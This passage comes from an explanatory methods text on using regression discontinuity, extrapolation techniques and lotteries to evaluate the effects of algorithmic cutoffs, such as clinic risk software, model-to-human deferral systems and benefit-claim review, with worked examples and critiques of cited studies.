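The analyst fits a statistical model of how outcomes depend on these scores, or on a few summary measures of them if the clinic has used many versions. The model has separate curves for treated and untreated patients, which the analyst uses to predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment. The estimated effect is the average difference between the two predictions, with the most weight on patients whose score under the latest version is close to the cutoff.

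The method needs two main assumptions. The first extends the continuity assumption to the whole set of scores, so that patients with similar sets of scores would have similar average outcomes if the clinic treated all of them or none. The second is that the analyst can calculate the scores from the available data, which in practice means the clinic must keep every old version of its software and cutoff. The method is also slightly circular, because an early patient's own outcome may have helped train a later version. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues ignore this because, they argue, one patient barely changes the software.

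They tested the method on simulated patients with characteristics drawn from a US health survey. In each scenario, the clinic began updating after the first 400 patients and then updated again after every 100 more. The table shows one run of each scenario with 3,000 patients.

| What the clinic changed | Outcome | Estimated effect (95% interval) | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff, to refer 30% of patients | Attending a prevention visit | 24.0 points (19.3 to 28.8) | 24.7 points |
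| Cutoff, to refer 30% of patients | Change in cholesterol, mg/dL | −2.0 (−3.1 to −1.0) | −1.7 |
| Cutoff, to treat only where the benefit is large enough | Change in cholesterol, mg/dL | −3.0 (−3.9 to −2.0) | −2.7 |
| Software, to match predicted and actual risk | Heart disease or stroke | 13.2 points (3.9 to 22.5) | 9.0 points |
| Software, to remove race and gender | Heart disease or stroke | 12.8 points (3.4 to 22.1) | 9.0 points |

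Every interval included the true effect. The estimates were close to it when only the cutoff changed, but more than 40% too high when the software changed. Across 2,000 runs of each scenario, the method had smaller errors than four alternatives. In the last two scenarios, the simulated treatment increased heart disease and stroke, which would be unexpected for a prevention programme but does not affect the test of the method.

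Those alternatives were a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients and three methods that adjusted for patients' recorded characteristics. None was an ordinary RD that ignored the score updates, so the simulations show that the new method can work, but not how much better it is than the standard one.

The clinic can make the analysis easier by updating the model and cutoff cautiously. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues recommend waiting until enough patients have been seen, limiting how often the model or cutoff changes, and moving only part of the way towards each new version. Otherwise the software may respond to chance patterns in a few cases, and a single patient may influence later scores too much for the analyst to ignore.

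A harder problem is that the proof assumes early and late patients come from the same population and respond to treatment in the same way. But hospitals often update software because their patients or methods of care have changed. If a better drug became available around the time the clinic raised its cutoff, comparing early and late patients would mix the effects of the referral and the drug.

The framework also gives each patient only one score at the time of the decision. A hospital that rescored patients every 15 minutes and retrained its software would have to deal with updates and feedback together. It would need to record every score, the time of every alert and the software version that produced them.

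## Models that hand uncertain cases to a person

In a deferring system, a model answers most cases alone and hands the rest to a person, whereas the Stanford software only alerted staff when to check more closely on patients already in their care. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, show how to measure what the person adds. Their outcome is the accuracy of the final answer, while Berg counted defaults and Albright counted lenient bail decisions.

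### Reject scores and coverage

The system gives each case a reject score, which ideally estimates how much better a person would do than the model on that case. Cases at or above a cutoff go to the person. Coverage is the share of cases left to the model. An organisation with enough staff to review one case in ten can set the cutoff so that coverage is 90%.

A model's uncertainty is a poor guide to which cases it should hand to a person, because the cases it finds hard may be just as hard for the person. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) argued in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* that good automation depends on estimating both the algorithm's and the human's errors on each case.

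In RD terms, the reject score is the running variable and the hand-over is the trigger. Y(1) is whether the person's answer is right, and Y(0) is whether the model's answer is right. The effect at the cutoff is the person's accuracy minus the model's on cases with that score. The design is sharp, and the continuity assumption is that neither the person's accuracy nor the model's would jump at the cutoff.

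### When the model's answer is on record

Some organisations know what the model would have answered on the cases it handed over. Palomba and colleagues give the example of an online platform that moderates hate speech automatically but sends a few posts to human moderators. The platform can run its model on those posts too. If it also knows the right answers, it has both Y(1) and Y(0) for every deferred post:

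average effect on deferred cases = person's accuracy on them − model's accuracy on them

This needs no continuity assumption, and it covers every deferred case instead of only those at the cutoff.

The imaginary benefits agency is in the same position, because its software makes a recommendation on every claim, reviewed or not. Auditors would need to check only the claims where the officer and the software disagreed, since review changes nothing when they agree. Suppose officers do as well on all reviewed claims as they do at the cutoff, correcting 45 errors and creating 20 for every 1,000 claims. The agency would then need about 800 reviewed claims, or roughly 2,700 claims in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, whereas RD needed about 72,000 claims. The auditors would settle about 50 disagreements.

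An organisation that hands cases to people should log the model's answer, even if it never shows that answer to anyone. But the log is much less useful when nobody can establish the right answer. In lending and bail, the outcome is usually known only for applicants who got the loan or defendants who were released, so the log would show how often the reviewer and the model disagreed but often not which of them was right. A log also can't replace RD for measuring later harm. It might show that the software would have refused a claim the officer paid, but not whether the household would then have fallen into debt.

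Sometimes the model's answer is missing for deferred cases. Running the model may be expensive or disclose sensitive data, or a company may not want to give an outside auditor predictions that its system never acted on. RD can then estimate the effect at the cutoff. The auditor could still work out the average effect if the company released the model's accuracy on all cases, the whole system's accuracy and the share of cases deferred, because:

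system accuracy − model's accuracy alone = share deferred × average effect on deferred cases

In another of the paper's examples, doctors used to diagnose every patient, and a model now diagnoses some of them. To measure what the model changed, the hospital needs the doctors' diagnoses for the patients the model diagnosed, which don't exist. RD still works here, with the sign of the effect reversed. The hospital could also pay doctors to diagnose a random sample of the model's patients.

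### The average effect and the effect at the cutoff

The average effect and the effect at the cutoff can have opposite signs. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases. The model is right on all cases with the lowest reject scores, and its accuracy falls steadily to 60% on those with the highest. People are right 80% of the time at every score.

| Coverage | Average effect on deferred cases | Effect at the cutoff | System accuracy |
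|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +4 points | −12 points | 83.2% |
| 50% | +10 points | 0 points | 85.0% |
| 80% | +16 points | +12 points | 83.2% |

At 20% coverage, people answer 8,000 cases and do 4 points better on them than the model would, so review looks worthwhile. But at the cutoff the model is right 92% of the time and people only 80%. Raising coverage to 21% would move 100 cases from people to the model and add about 12 right answers, which is 0.12 points of system accuracy. For any small change:

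change in system accuracy ≈ −(change in coverage) × (effect at the cutoff)

The organisation should let the model decide more cases when the effect of review at the cutoff is negative, and send more to people when it is positive. At 50% coverage the effect is zero and accuracy is at its highest. A manager who saw only the zero effect might abolish review, which would lower accuracy from 85% to 80%.

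A zero effect at the cutoff might also mean that review is useless because people and the model are equally accurate at every score. Or the reject score might rank cases backwards, so that people get the ones they are worst at. A zero could then mark the least accurate cutoff. The average effect on deferred cases helps to distinguish these possibilities, because it would be positive at the best cutoff, zero if review were useless, and negative if the ranking were backwards.

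The best cutoff also depends on available staff time. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, prove that the most accurate rule hands over a case when the person's expected advantage exceeds some threshold. The threshold is zero when staff time is unlimited and usually higher when staff time is short. If people could answer only 2,000 of the 10,000 cases in the example, the best available coverage would be 80%. The 12-point effect at that cutoff would show how much extra staff could add, not that the organisation had chosen badly.

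In an appendix, Palomba and colleagues also suggest choosing the cutoff where the effect is largest. That would be a poor way to maximise accuracy. In the example, the effect approaches its maximum of 20 points as coverage approaches 100%, when people review almost no cases.

### Seven systems on five datasets

Palomba and colleagues tested both methods on 50,000 synthetic cases and four real datasets: 10,000 images of everyday objects and animals, 10,000 galaxy photographs, 25,000 tweets that might be hateful or offensive, and 4,400 chest X-rays. They set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing and tried coverage levels from 10% to 90%.

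The study compared seven systems that hand some cases to a person. The simplest, Selective Prediction, hands over the cases the model is least sure about. Compare Confidence, based on the work of Raghu and colleagues, uses a second model to predict whether the person would be right. The other five take people's mistakes into account while training the main model.

The researchers built the synthetic data so that people did better on some cases and the model on others. The most accurate system, Asymmetric SoftMax, produced these results:

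| Coverage | Average effect on deferred cases | Effect at the cutoff | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +19.9 points | −35.6 points | 84.6% |
| 40% | +35.3 points | −34.5 points (not significant) | 90.0% |
| 50% | +40.6 points | +28.8 points (not significant) | 89.2% |
| 60% | +40.6 points | +48.5 points | 85.3% |
| 90% | +40.2 points | +37.2 points | 73.2% |

The average effect was positive at every coverage level. It ranged from 9.5 to 41.7 points in the main text and from 8.3 to 40.6 in the appendix. The appendix figures fit the reported accuracies better, since people alone scored 77.2% and the model alone 68.9%, a difference of 8.3 points.

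At 20% coverage, people helped greatly on the average deferred case but did much worse than the model at the cutoff. The cutoff effect changed sign between 40% and 50% coverage, close to where accuracy peaked. The formula for small changes predicted the results fairly well. The cutoff effect was about −35 points at both 20% and 30% coverage, so raising coverage from 20% to 30% should have added about 3.5 points of accuracy, and it added 3.0. Selective Prediction, which doesn't account for what people are good at, never exceeded 82.5% accuracy on the same data.

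On the real data, the best system for each dataset had a clearly positive average effect for everyday images, tweets and X-rays, reaching 21 to 30 points. For galaxies, the average effect was negative at coverage of 60% or less and indistinguishable from zero above that. People working alone classified 74% of galaxies correctly, compared with 84% for the model.

On the real data, only 13 of about 240 estimated cutoff effects met the study's threshold for significance, and 10 of those were for galaxies. The threshold was strict, a p-value below about 0.000075, because the researchers corrected for 665 tests. The test sets were also small. With about 880 X-rays and 90% coverage, for example, fewer than 100 images lay above the cutoff. In several datasets accuracy hardly changed with coverage, which suggests that people and the model were about equally good near the cutoff.

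One exception was a 34.8-point advantage for people on tweets at 90% coverage, which implied that people should answer more of the tweets. System accuracy did rise when coverage was lower, from 90.8% at 90% coverage to 93.0% at 70%.

In the galaxy data, the cutoff effect with the best system ranged from −15 to −23 points at coverage levels of 20% to 60%. But effects also appeared at false cutoffs, and most density tests found a jump, although nobody had manipulated the scores. The reject scores were bunched around one value, so accuracy could change sharply over a tiny range of scores, and RD can produce a false jump where the slope is steep. The recorded answers show that the estimates were still roughly right. Together, the cutoff effects predict that raising coverage from 20% to 60% would add about 7.4 points of accuracy, and the actual gain was 6.1.

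Another check used a coin toss as a placebo outcome. Passing it gave little evidence for the continuity assumption, because a coin toss is unrelated to the reject score whether or not the assumption holds.

Recorded answers also allowed comparisons between groups of patients. At 80% coverage, handing X-rays to a person raised accuracy by 26.2 points for men and 14.5 for women, and only the result for men was statistically significant. Judging from the published p-values, a gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in ten even if the true effects were equal, so Palomba and colleagues went too far in concluding that the system benefits male patients but not female ones.

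### Stored answers and live reviewers

The human "answers" in these experiments were labels that annotators had given earlier, outside any deferring system. The annotators did not see the model's output or know that a model had passed the case to them.

*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) used one randomly drawn annotation of each galaxy as the person's answer, and the answer most annotators gave as the correct one. It treated tweets similarly, with three annotations each. If at least two of three annotators agree, a randomly chosen one will match the majority at least two-thirds of the time, even if all three were guessing. This probably makes people look more accurate than they are.

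People may also behave differently when they know that a model has deferred to them. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that people's accuracy on wildlife conservation data depended significantly on what they were told about the model's prediction and its decision to defer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians who decided how to treat patients with acute breathing problems. For some clinicians, the software hid predictions likely to be wrong and displayed "the model defers to you". On those predictions, clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that patients had, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. Their overall accuracy was 55%, compared with 62% without AI, though that difference could be due to chance.

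Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness might explain some of the change. They may also have taken the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. An evaluation using stored answers would still have put their miss rate at only 31%.

Palomba and colleagues treat extra effort on deferred cases as a possible violation of the continuity assumption. But if people would react the same way to any case handed to them, their average accuracy on deferred cases would still change smoothly with the score. Regression discontinuity on a live system would then correctly measure the effect of deferral, including that reaction.

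A reviewer's accuracy can also change over a working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. In the human labels for the everyday images, Mou and colleagues found nine annotators whose accuracy dropped by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session. These nine were selected for their decline, so they are weak evidence about annotators in general, but the radiologists' results suggest that the effect of deferring a case could depend on when it reaches the reviewer.

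Moving the cutoff may change how well people perform, because it changes the mix of cases they see. Systems that defer to people often defer rare kinds of case. Pesenti and colleagues tested three such systems on chest X-rays where one class made up 3% of the training images. When the systems deferred 10% of all cases (90% coverage), they deferred between 38% and 48% of that class.

They then asked 226 people recruited online to classify 150 galaxies each as smooth or not smooth. People classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the galaxies were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were smooth, possibly because they expected a more even mix and began to doubt their answers after giving the same one many times in a row. Trained reviewers who know what mix to expect might do better.

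The formula for small changes assumes that people remain equally accurate on the cases they still answer. In the worked example, raising coverage from 50% to 51% should barely change system accuracy. But if the new mix of cases lowered people's accuracy by half a percentage point on the remaining 4,900, the system would get about 25 fewer cases right, and the RD estimate from the old cutoff could not have predicted that loss.

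## How far an estimate carries from the cutoff

An organisation that has measured the effect of review at one cutoff will usually have further questions. The benefits agency might ask how much review helps claims scoring 80 or 95, what would happen if it moved the cutoff from 70 to 60, and what it gains from having a review rule at all. A good answer to one of these questions can be wrong for another. In the deferring systems, for example, review could help the average case but do harm at the cutoff.

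Let S(x, c) be the average effect of review on claims scoring x when the agency's cutoff is c. At the present cutoff of 70, RD estimates S(70, 70), and the effect on claims scoring 80 is S(80, 70). If the agency lowered the cutoff to 60, officers would have more files to read and might read each one less carefully, so S(80, 60) could differ from S(80, 70). Having the rule may also change how claimants and staff behave on claims that nobody reviews, and S leaves out that part of the rule's value.

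### Following the slope

Dong and Lewbel (2015), in *Identifying the Effect of Changing the Policy Threshold in Regression Discontinuity Models*, show that data near the cutoff reveal how fast the effect is changing there, as well as how large it is. The gap between the two fitted lines at the cutoff is the effect, and the difference between their slopes is the rate at which the effect changes with the score:

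slope of the effect = slope just above the cutoff − slope just below it

Suppose review lowers the agency's error rate by 4 percentage points at a score of 70. The error rate rises by 0.3 points per score point among unreviewed claims and by 0.1 among reviewed ones, so the effect grows by 0.2 points per score point. Ten points higher, at a score of 80, it would be:

−4 − (0.2 × 10) = −6 points

This assumes that the slope stays the same from 70 to 80, which the agency cannot check because it has no unreviewed claims above 70. If the slope could change by up to 0.04 per score point, the estimate could be off by up to ½ × 0.04 × 10² = 2 points, and the effect at 80 would lie between −4 and −8. The analyst has to choose the 0.04 from knowledge of the subject, as with Kolesár and Rothe's limit on curvature in the mortgage study.

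The possible error grows with the square of the distance from the cutoff. At a score of 90 the estimate is −8, but the range is −16 to 0. Averaged over all reviewed claims, from 70 to 100, the effect would be −7, with a range from −13 to −1. Since officers review 30% of claims, abolishing review would add between 0.3 and 3.9 errors per 100 claims, and that assumes nobody would change their behaviour in response. An agency could hardly use so wide a range to decide whether to keep its officers.

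Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. If claims are spread evenly across scores and the bandwidth is ten points, the margin of error at a score of 80 is about twice the margin at the cutoff of 70, because the analyst must extend the lower line a full bandwidth beyond its data. A margin of 2 points at the cutoff becomes about 4 points at 80, which widens the range from between −8 and −4 to roughly between −12 and 0.

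In a fuzzy design, the analyst must also allow for the share of compliers changing with the score. Dong and Lewbel's formula is:

slope of the effect for compliers = (change in outcome slope − effect × change in treatment slope) ÷ jump in treatment rate

Suppose review prevents 6 errors per 100 compliers at the cutoff, and crossing the cutoff raises the review rate by 50 percentage points. If the slope of the error rate falls by 0.2 percentage points per score point at the cutoff and the slope of the review rate rises by 1 percentage point per score point, the effect of review on the error rate changes by (−0.2 + 0.06) ÷ 0.5 = −0.28 percentage points per score point, so review prevents more errors as the score rises near the cutoff.

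The slope is more useful for showing which way an effect changes than for predicting its size far from the cutoff. Dong and Lewbel applied their method to the Adams Scholarship, which waives tuition at Massachusetts public colleges for students whose test scores pass a cutoff. Joshua Goodman had found that eligibility led 7.6% of students at the cutoff to choose a four-year public college instead of a private one. Dong and Lewbel found that this effect fell steeply as scores rose, presumably because stronger students had better private colleges to choose from. Goodman had found the same pattern by comparing students from before and after the scholarship began, which makes the direction more believable.

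Longer extrapolations can fail badly. In *Wanna Get Away?*, Angrist and Rokkanen (2015) studied three selective public schools in Boston that admit students on an index of exam results and grades. They tried to estimate how attending the most selective, Boston Latin School, affected the maths scores of applicants 15 percentile points above its cutoff. The estimated effect changed sign when they replaced a quadratic curve with a cubic one.

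### Matching on other characteristics

Angrist and Rokkanen therefore looked for characteristics that could account for the link between the index and later test scores. If two groups of applicants have the same earlier test results and family background, and the index says nothing more about how they would do, applicants on one side of the cutoff can stand in for those on the other. The assumption is:

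average outcome given score and characteristics = average outcome given characteristics alone

It must hold both for outcomes with treatment and for outcomes without it.

Suppose that 15% of the benefits agency's decisions on unreviewed claims from self-employed people are wrong at every score, compared with 5% for employees. Self-employed people make 70% of the claims scoring 80. Without review, the expected error rate at 80 would be 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12%. If 7% of the decisions on reviewed claims at that score are wrong, review prevents 5 errors per 100 claims.

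This assumption can be tested directly, unlike most assumptions of its kind. If it holds, the error rate among unreviewed self-employed claimants should not rise or fall with the score, and the same should be true of every other group on each side of the cutoff. If the assumption fails over the full range of scores, the analyst can look for a narrower range around the cutoff where it seems to hold. But the test covers unreviewed claims only below 70, while the estimate at 80 depends on what the error rate above 70 would be without review. In a small sample, the test may also miss a real relationship between the score and the error rate.

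In Boston, controlling for earlier test scores and demographics largely removed the link between admissions ranking and later test scores for students applying to enter in ninth grade. Angrist and Rokkanen then estimated that Boston Latin School had little effect on the test scores of applicants well above its cutoff, similar to the RD result at the cutoff. They also estimated that applicants who fell well short of the cutoff for the O'Bryant School, the least selective school, would have gained almost a fifth of a standard deviation in English by attending.

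Boston was a favourable case because the researchers had measures of ability that were not part of the admission index, so students with the same earlier test scores could have quite different index values. Most risk software, however, calculates the score from recorded inputs by a fixed formula. Two claims with identical inputs get identical scores, and officers review both or neither. An analyst who matches claims on every input therefore has no unreviewed claims to compare with the reviewed ones. Liu and colleagues describe this as a failure of overlap, the requirement that similar cases sometimes get different treatment.

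Matching on only some of the inputs makes a comparison possible again, but it also makes the assumption hard to believe. Suppose the software uses income, rent, household size and recent changes of address. An analyst could match claimants on the first three and compare those who fall on different sides of the cutoff because some have moved recently. The comparison is valid only if a recent move is unrelated to errors among otherwise similar claims, but the software's designers presumably included recent moves because they help predict errors.

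The same inputs can produce different scores if the agency updates its software, as Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues showed for a clinic, or if the score has a random element. Otherwise, the analyst has to find another group of cases to which the cutoff applies differently.

### Running the algorithm on near neighbours

An analyst with a copy of the algorithm can identify cases that nearly got different treatment. Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, make many small random changes to each case's inputs and run the algorithm on every altered version. If 30 of 100 altered versions of a claim score 70 or more, the claim's chance of review is about 0.3. As the changes get smaller, this share approaches a limit that Narita and Yata call the approximate propensity score.

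The analyst keeps only cases where the share is strictly between 0 and 1, then compares those the algorithm selected for treatment with those it did not, adjusting for the share. If staff can ignore the algorithm, the analyst uses its recommendation as an instrument, with the same assumptions as in a fuzzy design.

Narita and Yata used the approximate propensity score to study American relief funding for hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, which was allocated by a rule based on hospitals' characteristics. A simple regression suggested that each extra $1 million allowed a hospital to take 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. After they adjusted for the score, the estimate became a decrease of 1.03 to 4.08 patients, and they concluded that the funding had little or no effect.

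The method cannot show what review does for a claim scoring 95. All nearby claims also go to an officer, so the share reviewed is 1 and the analyst has to drop the claim. Narita and Yata prove that the data identify an effect only where this share, the approximate propensity score, is strictly between 0 and 1. Their method is most useful when the algorithm makes some choices at random, or when a rule combines several cutoffs and the method can use cases all along the boundary. It adds little for an agency with one score and one fixed cutoff.

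### Groups with different cutoffs

Some high-scoring cases are untreated if another group faces a higher cutoff. In *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs*, Cattaneo, Keele and colleagues (2018) use such a group to estimate effects between the two cutoffs.

Their example is a Colombian programme of subsidised student loans. Colombia ranks students by their school-leaving exam from 1 (best) to 1,000 (worst). From 2000 to 2008, students needed a rank of 850 or better to qualify for a loan. Cutoffs then varied by region and year, and the study's comparison group, from 2009 and 2010, needed 571 or better. A student ranked 650 could get a loan under the earlier rule but not the later one. The table shows the share of students who went on to higher education.

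| | Earlier group (cutoff 850) | Later group (cutoff 571) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 850, without loan eligibility | 52.5% | 66.7% |
| Rank 650 | 75.6% (eligible) | 70.6% (not eligible) |

The plain difference at a rank of 650 is only 5 percentage points. But the earlier group was 14.2 points less likely to enrol at a rank of 850, when neither group could get a loan. If that gap would have been the same at 650, then 70.6 − 14.2 = 56.4% of the earlier group would have enrolled without loans. The estimated effect at 650 is about 19 points (95% interval 8.0 to 33.6), compared with 13.7 at the 850 cutoff. In general:

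effect = difference between the groups at the new score − difference between them, both untreated, at the lower cutoff

This is difference-in-differences with scores in place of dates. The key assumption is that the gap between the groups' untreated outcomes stays constant as the score changes. Cattaneo and colleagues tested whether the gap was constant among students ranked worse than 850, where neither group could get a loan, and found no significant change.

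The apparent growth in the effect still depends heavily on this assumption. It implies that enrolment without loans would have risen by only 3.9 points between ranks 850 and 650 in the earlier group, as it did in the later one. With a rise of 9.4 points instead, the effect at 650 would be 13.7 points, the same as at the cutoff. The two groups left school in different years, and far more of the later group were enrolling without loans, so a difference of that size between their rises is quite possible.

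Berg's mortgage bank had a rule that might suit this method. After May 2009, review started at a rating of 6 for loans of 90% to 100% of the property's value, but only at 8 for loans of 72% to 90%. An analyst could use loans rated 6 and 7 in the second group to estimate what would have happened to those in the first group without review. The different cutoffs that Wikipedia's language editions used for the same flag could serve the same purpose, but Wikipedia's three flag cutoffs could not, because each introduced a different flag.

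### How moving the cutoff changes review itself

All these methods estimate effects under an existing rule. Predicting the effect at a new cutoff also requires an assumption that Dong and Lewbel call local policy invariance. Under this assumption, a very small move of the cutoff must not change how much claims with a given score benefit from review. If that holds, the slope of the effect also shows how the RD estimate would change after a small move.

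Moving a cutoff might change the effect of the treatment itself. Lowering the cutoff for a merit award could make the award less prestigious or increase competition for the scholarships that winners apply for. Sending more children to summer school could make classes larger or change the mix of pupils. An analyst may be able to account for class size, but only after measuring it.

Human review is especially likely to have this problem because reviewers have limited time. Suppose an agency handles 5,000 claims a year, spread evenly over the scores. Officers review the 1,500 claims that score 70 or more and prevent 4 errors per 100, or 60 in all. Lowering the cutoff to 60 adds 500 claims, so without more staff, officers would have a quarter less time for each one. If the benefit of a review is proportional to the time spent on it, they would prevent only 3 errors per 100 claims, and the total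 for all 2,000 would still be 60.

Even a one-point change in the cutoff has this problem. Lowering it from 70 to 69 would add 50 claims and, according to the RD estimate, prevent 2 more errors. But officers would have about 3% less time for each of the other 1,500 claims, which would lead to about 2 additional errors. The RD estimate therefore reliably predicts the effect of a small change only if the agency also adds enough staff to keep the workload per officer the same.

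Liu and colleagues cite a digital health programme that did well in a pilot but proved ineffective in a larger trial, because the charity running it had few staff and helping more patients delayed its help to others.

Staff may also pay less attention to each alert when there are more of them. Liu and colleagues cite a widely used model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one evaluation, it produced alerts for 18% of all hospital patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. They warn that so many alerts can cause alert fatigue, in which staff start to disregard alerts. Lowering a cutoff could also cause alert fatigue, even if the extra alerts took almost no time to read.

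### When people respond to the rule

People may also change their behaviour because a cutoff exists, whichever side they end up on. RD misses any response that is the same on both sides. Imai, Nishida and Okamoto (2026), in *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs*, argue that such responses can outweigh the effect RD measures.

One study reanalysed a scholarship experiment in Malawi. In February 2015, researchers offered randomly chosen students 4,500 kwacha (about $9.70) if they came in the top 15% in an exam that June. A control group received no offer. The students took another test in March 2016, five months after the winners got their money.

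Comparing students just above and just below the cutoff in the scholarship group shows the effect of getting the award. Imai and colleagues also wanted to find the effect of the offer itself by comparing students who narrowly missed the award with similar students in the control group. Random assignment alone does not make this possible, because the offer may have changed how hard students worked, so a control student with the same June mark could differ in other ways.

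The economists therefore compared students with the same rank within their own group. The cutoff fell at about the 89th percentile of the students they analysed. They assumed that the offer might raise or lower marks but would not change the order of students, so that the student at the 89th percentile with the offer would also have been there without it. The total effect at the cutoff then has two parts:

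total effect = effect of receiving the award + effect of responding to the offer

For sixth-graders, on the study's scale of test scores, the estimates were:

−0.66 = 0.42 − 1.07

The scholarship appears to have lowered later scores once the response to the offer is included, although an RD study would have found that it raised them. Imai and colleagues suggest that the demanding target discouraged students. The original researchers had found that motivation to study fell except among students who were already doing well.

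The evidence for a harmful response is stronger than the evidence that the whole scheme did harm. The 95% interval for the response, −1.63 to −0.05, excludes zero, but the interval for the total, −1.67 to 0.71, includes it. The effect of the award is also very uncertain. With a bandwidth chosen for RD, the estimate is 0.42, which falls outside its own interval of 0.60 to 3.02. This can happen because the interval is corrected for bias and the estimate is not, but a correction this large is a reason to distrust the exact figures.

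Discouragement by a distant target also probably doesn't explain the result for students at the cutoff, who had a realistic chance of winning. Disappointment at narrowly missing the award might explain it better. In that case, part of the apparent benefit of getting the award would be harm to those who just missed it.

Among fifth-graders, the award also appeared to help slightly, but the estimated response to the offer was close to zero, and its sign depended on the bandwidth. The Malawi study therefore supports the claim that RD can miss an important response more strongly than the claim that scholarships usually discourage students.

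Imai and colleagues also tried a weaker assumption, which lets students' ranks change as long as those at the cutoff would have had the same average rank without the offer. Under it, the estimated response for sixth-graders was between −1.50 and −1.07. Students' original ranks must also contain no further information about how they would have done without the offer, which may not be true if the offer affected some kinds of student much more than others.

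A review rule could lead claimants to fill in the form more carefully because they know an officer might read their file, even if they don't know their score. Suppose this lowers the error rate by 0.5 percentage points on all claims, and review lowers it by a further 4 points on the 30% that officers read. The rule then lowers the overall error rate by 0.5 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.7 points. An RD estimate would not include the 0.5-point reduction, because it applies equally on both sides of the cutoff.

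### Lotteries near the cutoff

Organisations can avoid much of this guesswork by randomising some review decisions. The agency could review every claim scoring above 80, none scoring below 60, and a random selection of those from 60 to 80. It would then have reviewed and unreviewed claims at every score in the band and could measure directly how the effect of review changes with the score.

A lottery also needs far fewer claims than RD. In the earlier calculation, a trial needed 3,600 claims to detect a fall in the error rate from 9.0% to 6.5%. A fifth of claims score between 60 and 80, so the agency would need about 18,000 claims in total, compared with 72,000 for RD. At 5,000 claims a year, that would take less than four years.

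If the agency reviewed half the claims in the band, officers would do as many reviews as before. Some claims scoring 75 would lose their review and some scoring 65 would gain one. If review helped equally throughout the band, the total number of errors would not change. The agency could also make review more likely at higher scores, as long as it recorded each claim's probability of review, and then use that probability as Narita and Yata do.

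When staff have room for only some of the people with a given score, they can choose among them by lottery. Suppose an office has ten places on a course. Seven applicants have high scores and six more are tied just below them. The office admits the seven and draws lots among the six for the last three places. Comparing winners and losers within each tied group gives the effect of the course without assuming that outcomes change smoothly with the score. If the number of places varies from week to week, ties will occur at different scores, so the lotteries will cover a wider range.

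Kentucky used ties in this way in a programme that required unemployed people to attend employment and training services if they had a high predicted chance of using up their unemployment benefits. In *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective Than the Services Themselves?*, Black, Smith and colleagues (2003) found that, on average, the programme shortened people's time on benefits by about 2.2 weeks, reduced the benefits they received by about $143 and raised their later earnings by more than $1,050.

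Most of the effect came from people leaving benefits early. In a 2002 working paper, Black and colleagues reported that these people left when they learned they would have to attend, not when they received the services. The lottery therefore measured the combined effect of the requirement and the services, and the timing suggests that the requirement caused most of it. Berg made a similar argument about loan officers who expected a risk manager to read their files.

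The working paper also found no evidence that people with the longest expected time on benefits gained more from the programme, although the state had given them priority. People with high risk scores are likely to have bad outcomes, but they won't necessarily benefit most from help. Similarly, review may not have a larger effect on claims that score 95 at the benefits agency than on claims at the cutoff, and an estimate from the cutoff would not reveal this.

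A tie-breaking experiment can still leave an organisation with evidence about only a few scores. Donald Campbell, one of the inventors of RD, and Julian Stanley wrote in 1963 that both RD and tie-breaking experiments demonstrate an effect "only for a very narrow band of talent" (quoted in Angrist and Rokkanen).

A lottery among individual claims also cannot show what a heavier workload would do, because the reviewed and unreviewed claims come from the same busy office. To find that out, the agency would have to randomise the cutoff between offices, giving some a cutoff of 60 and others 70, and compare error rates on all their claims. Including offices with no review would show the rule's full effect, including any change in how carefully claimants fill in their forms, provided that claimants knew which rule applied to them. But the precision of such a trial depends mainly on the number of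 offices. With only ten, a single badly run office could change the result, even if it handled many thousands of claims.
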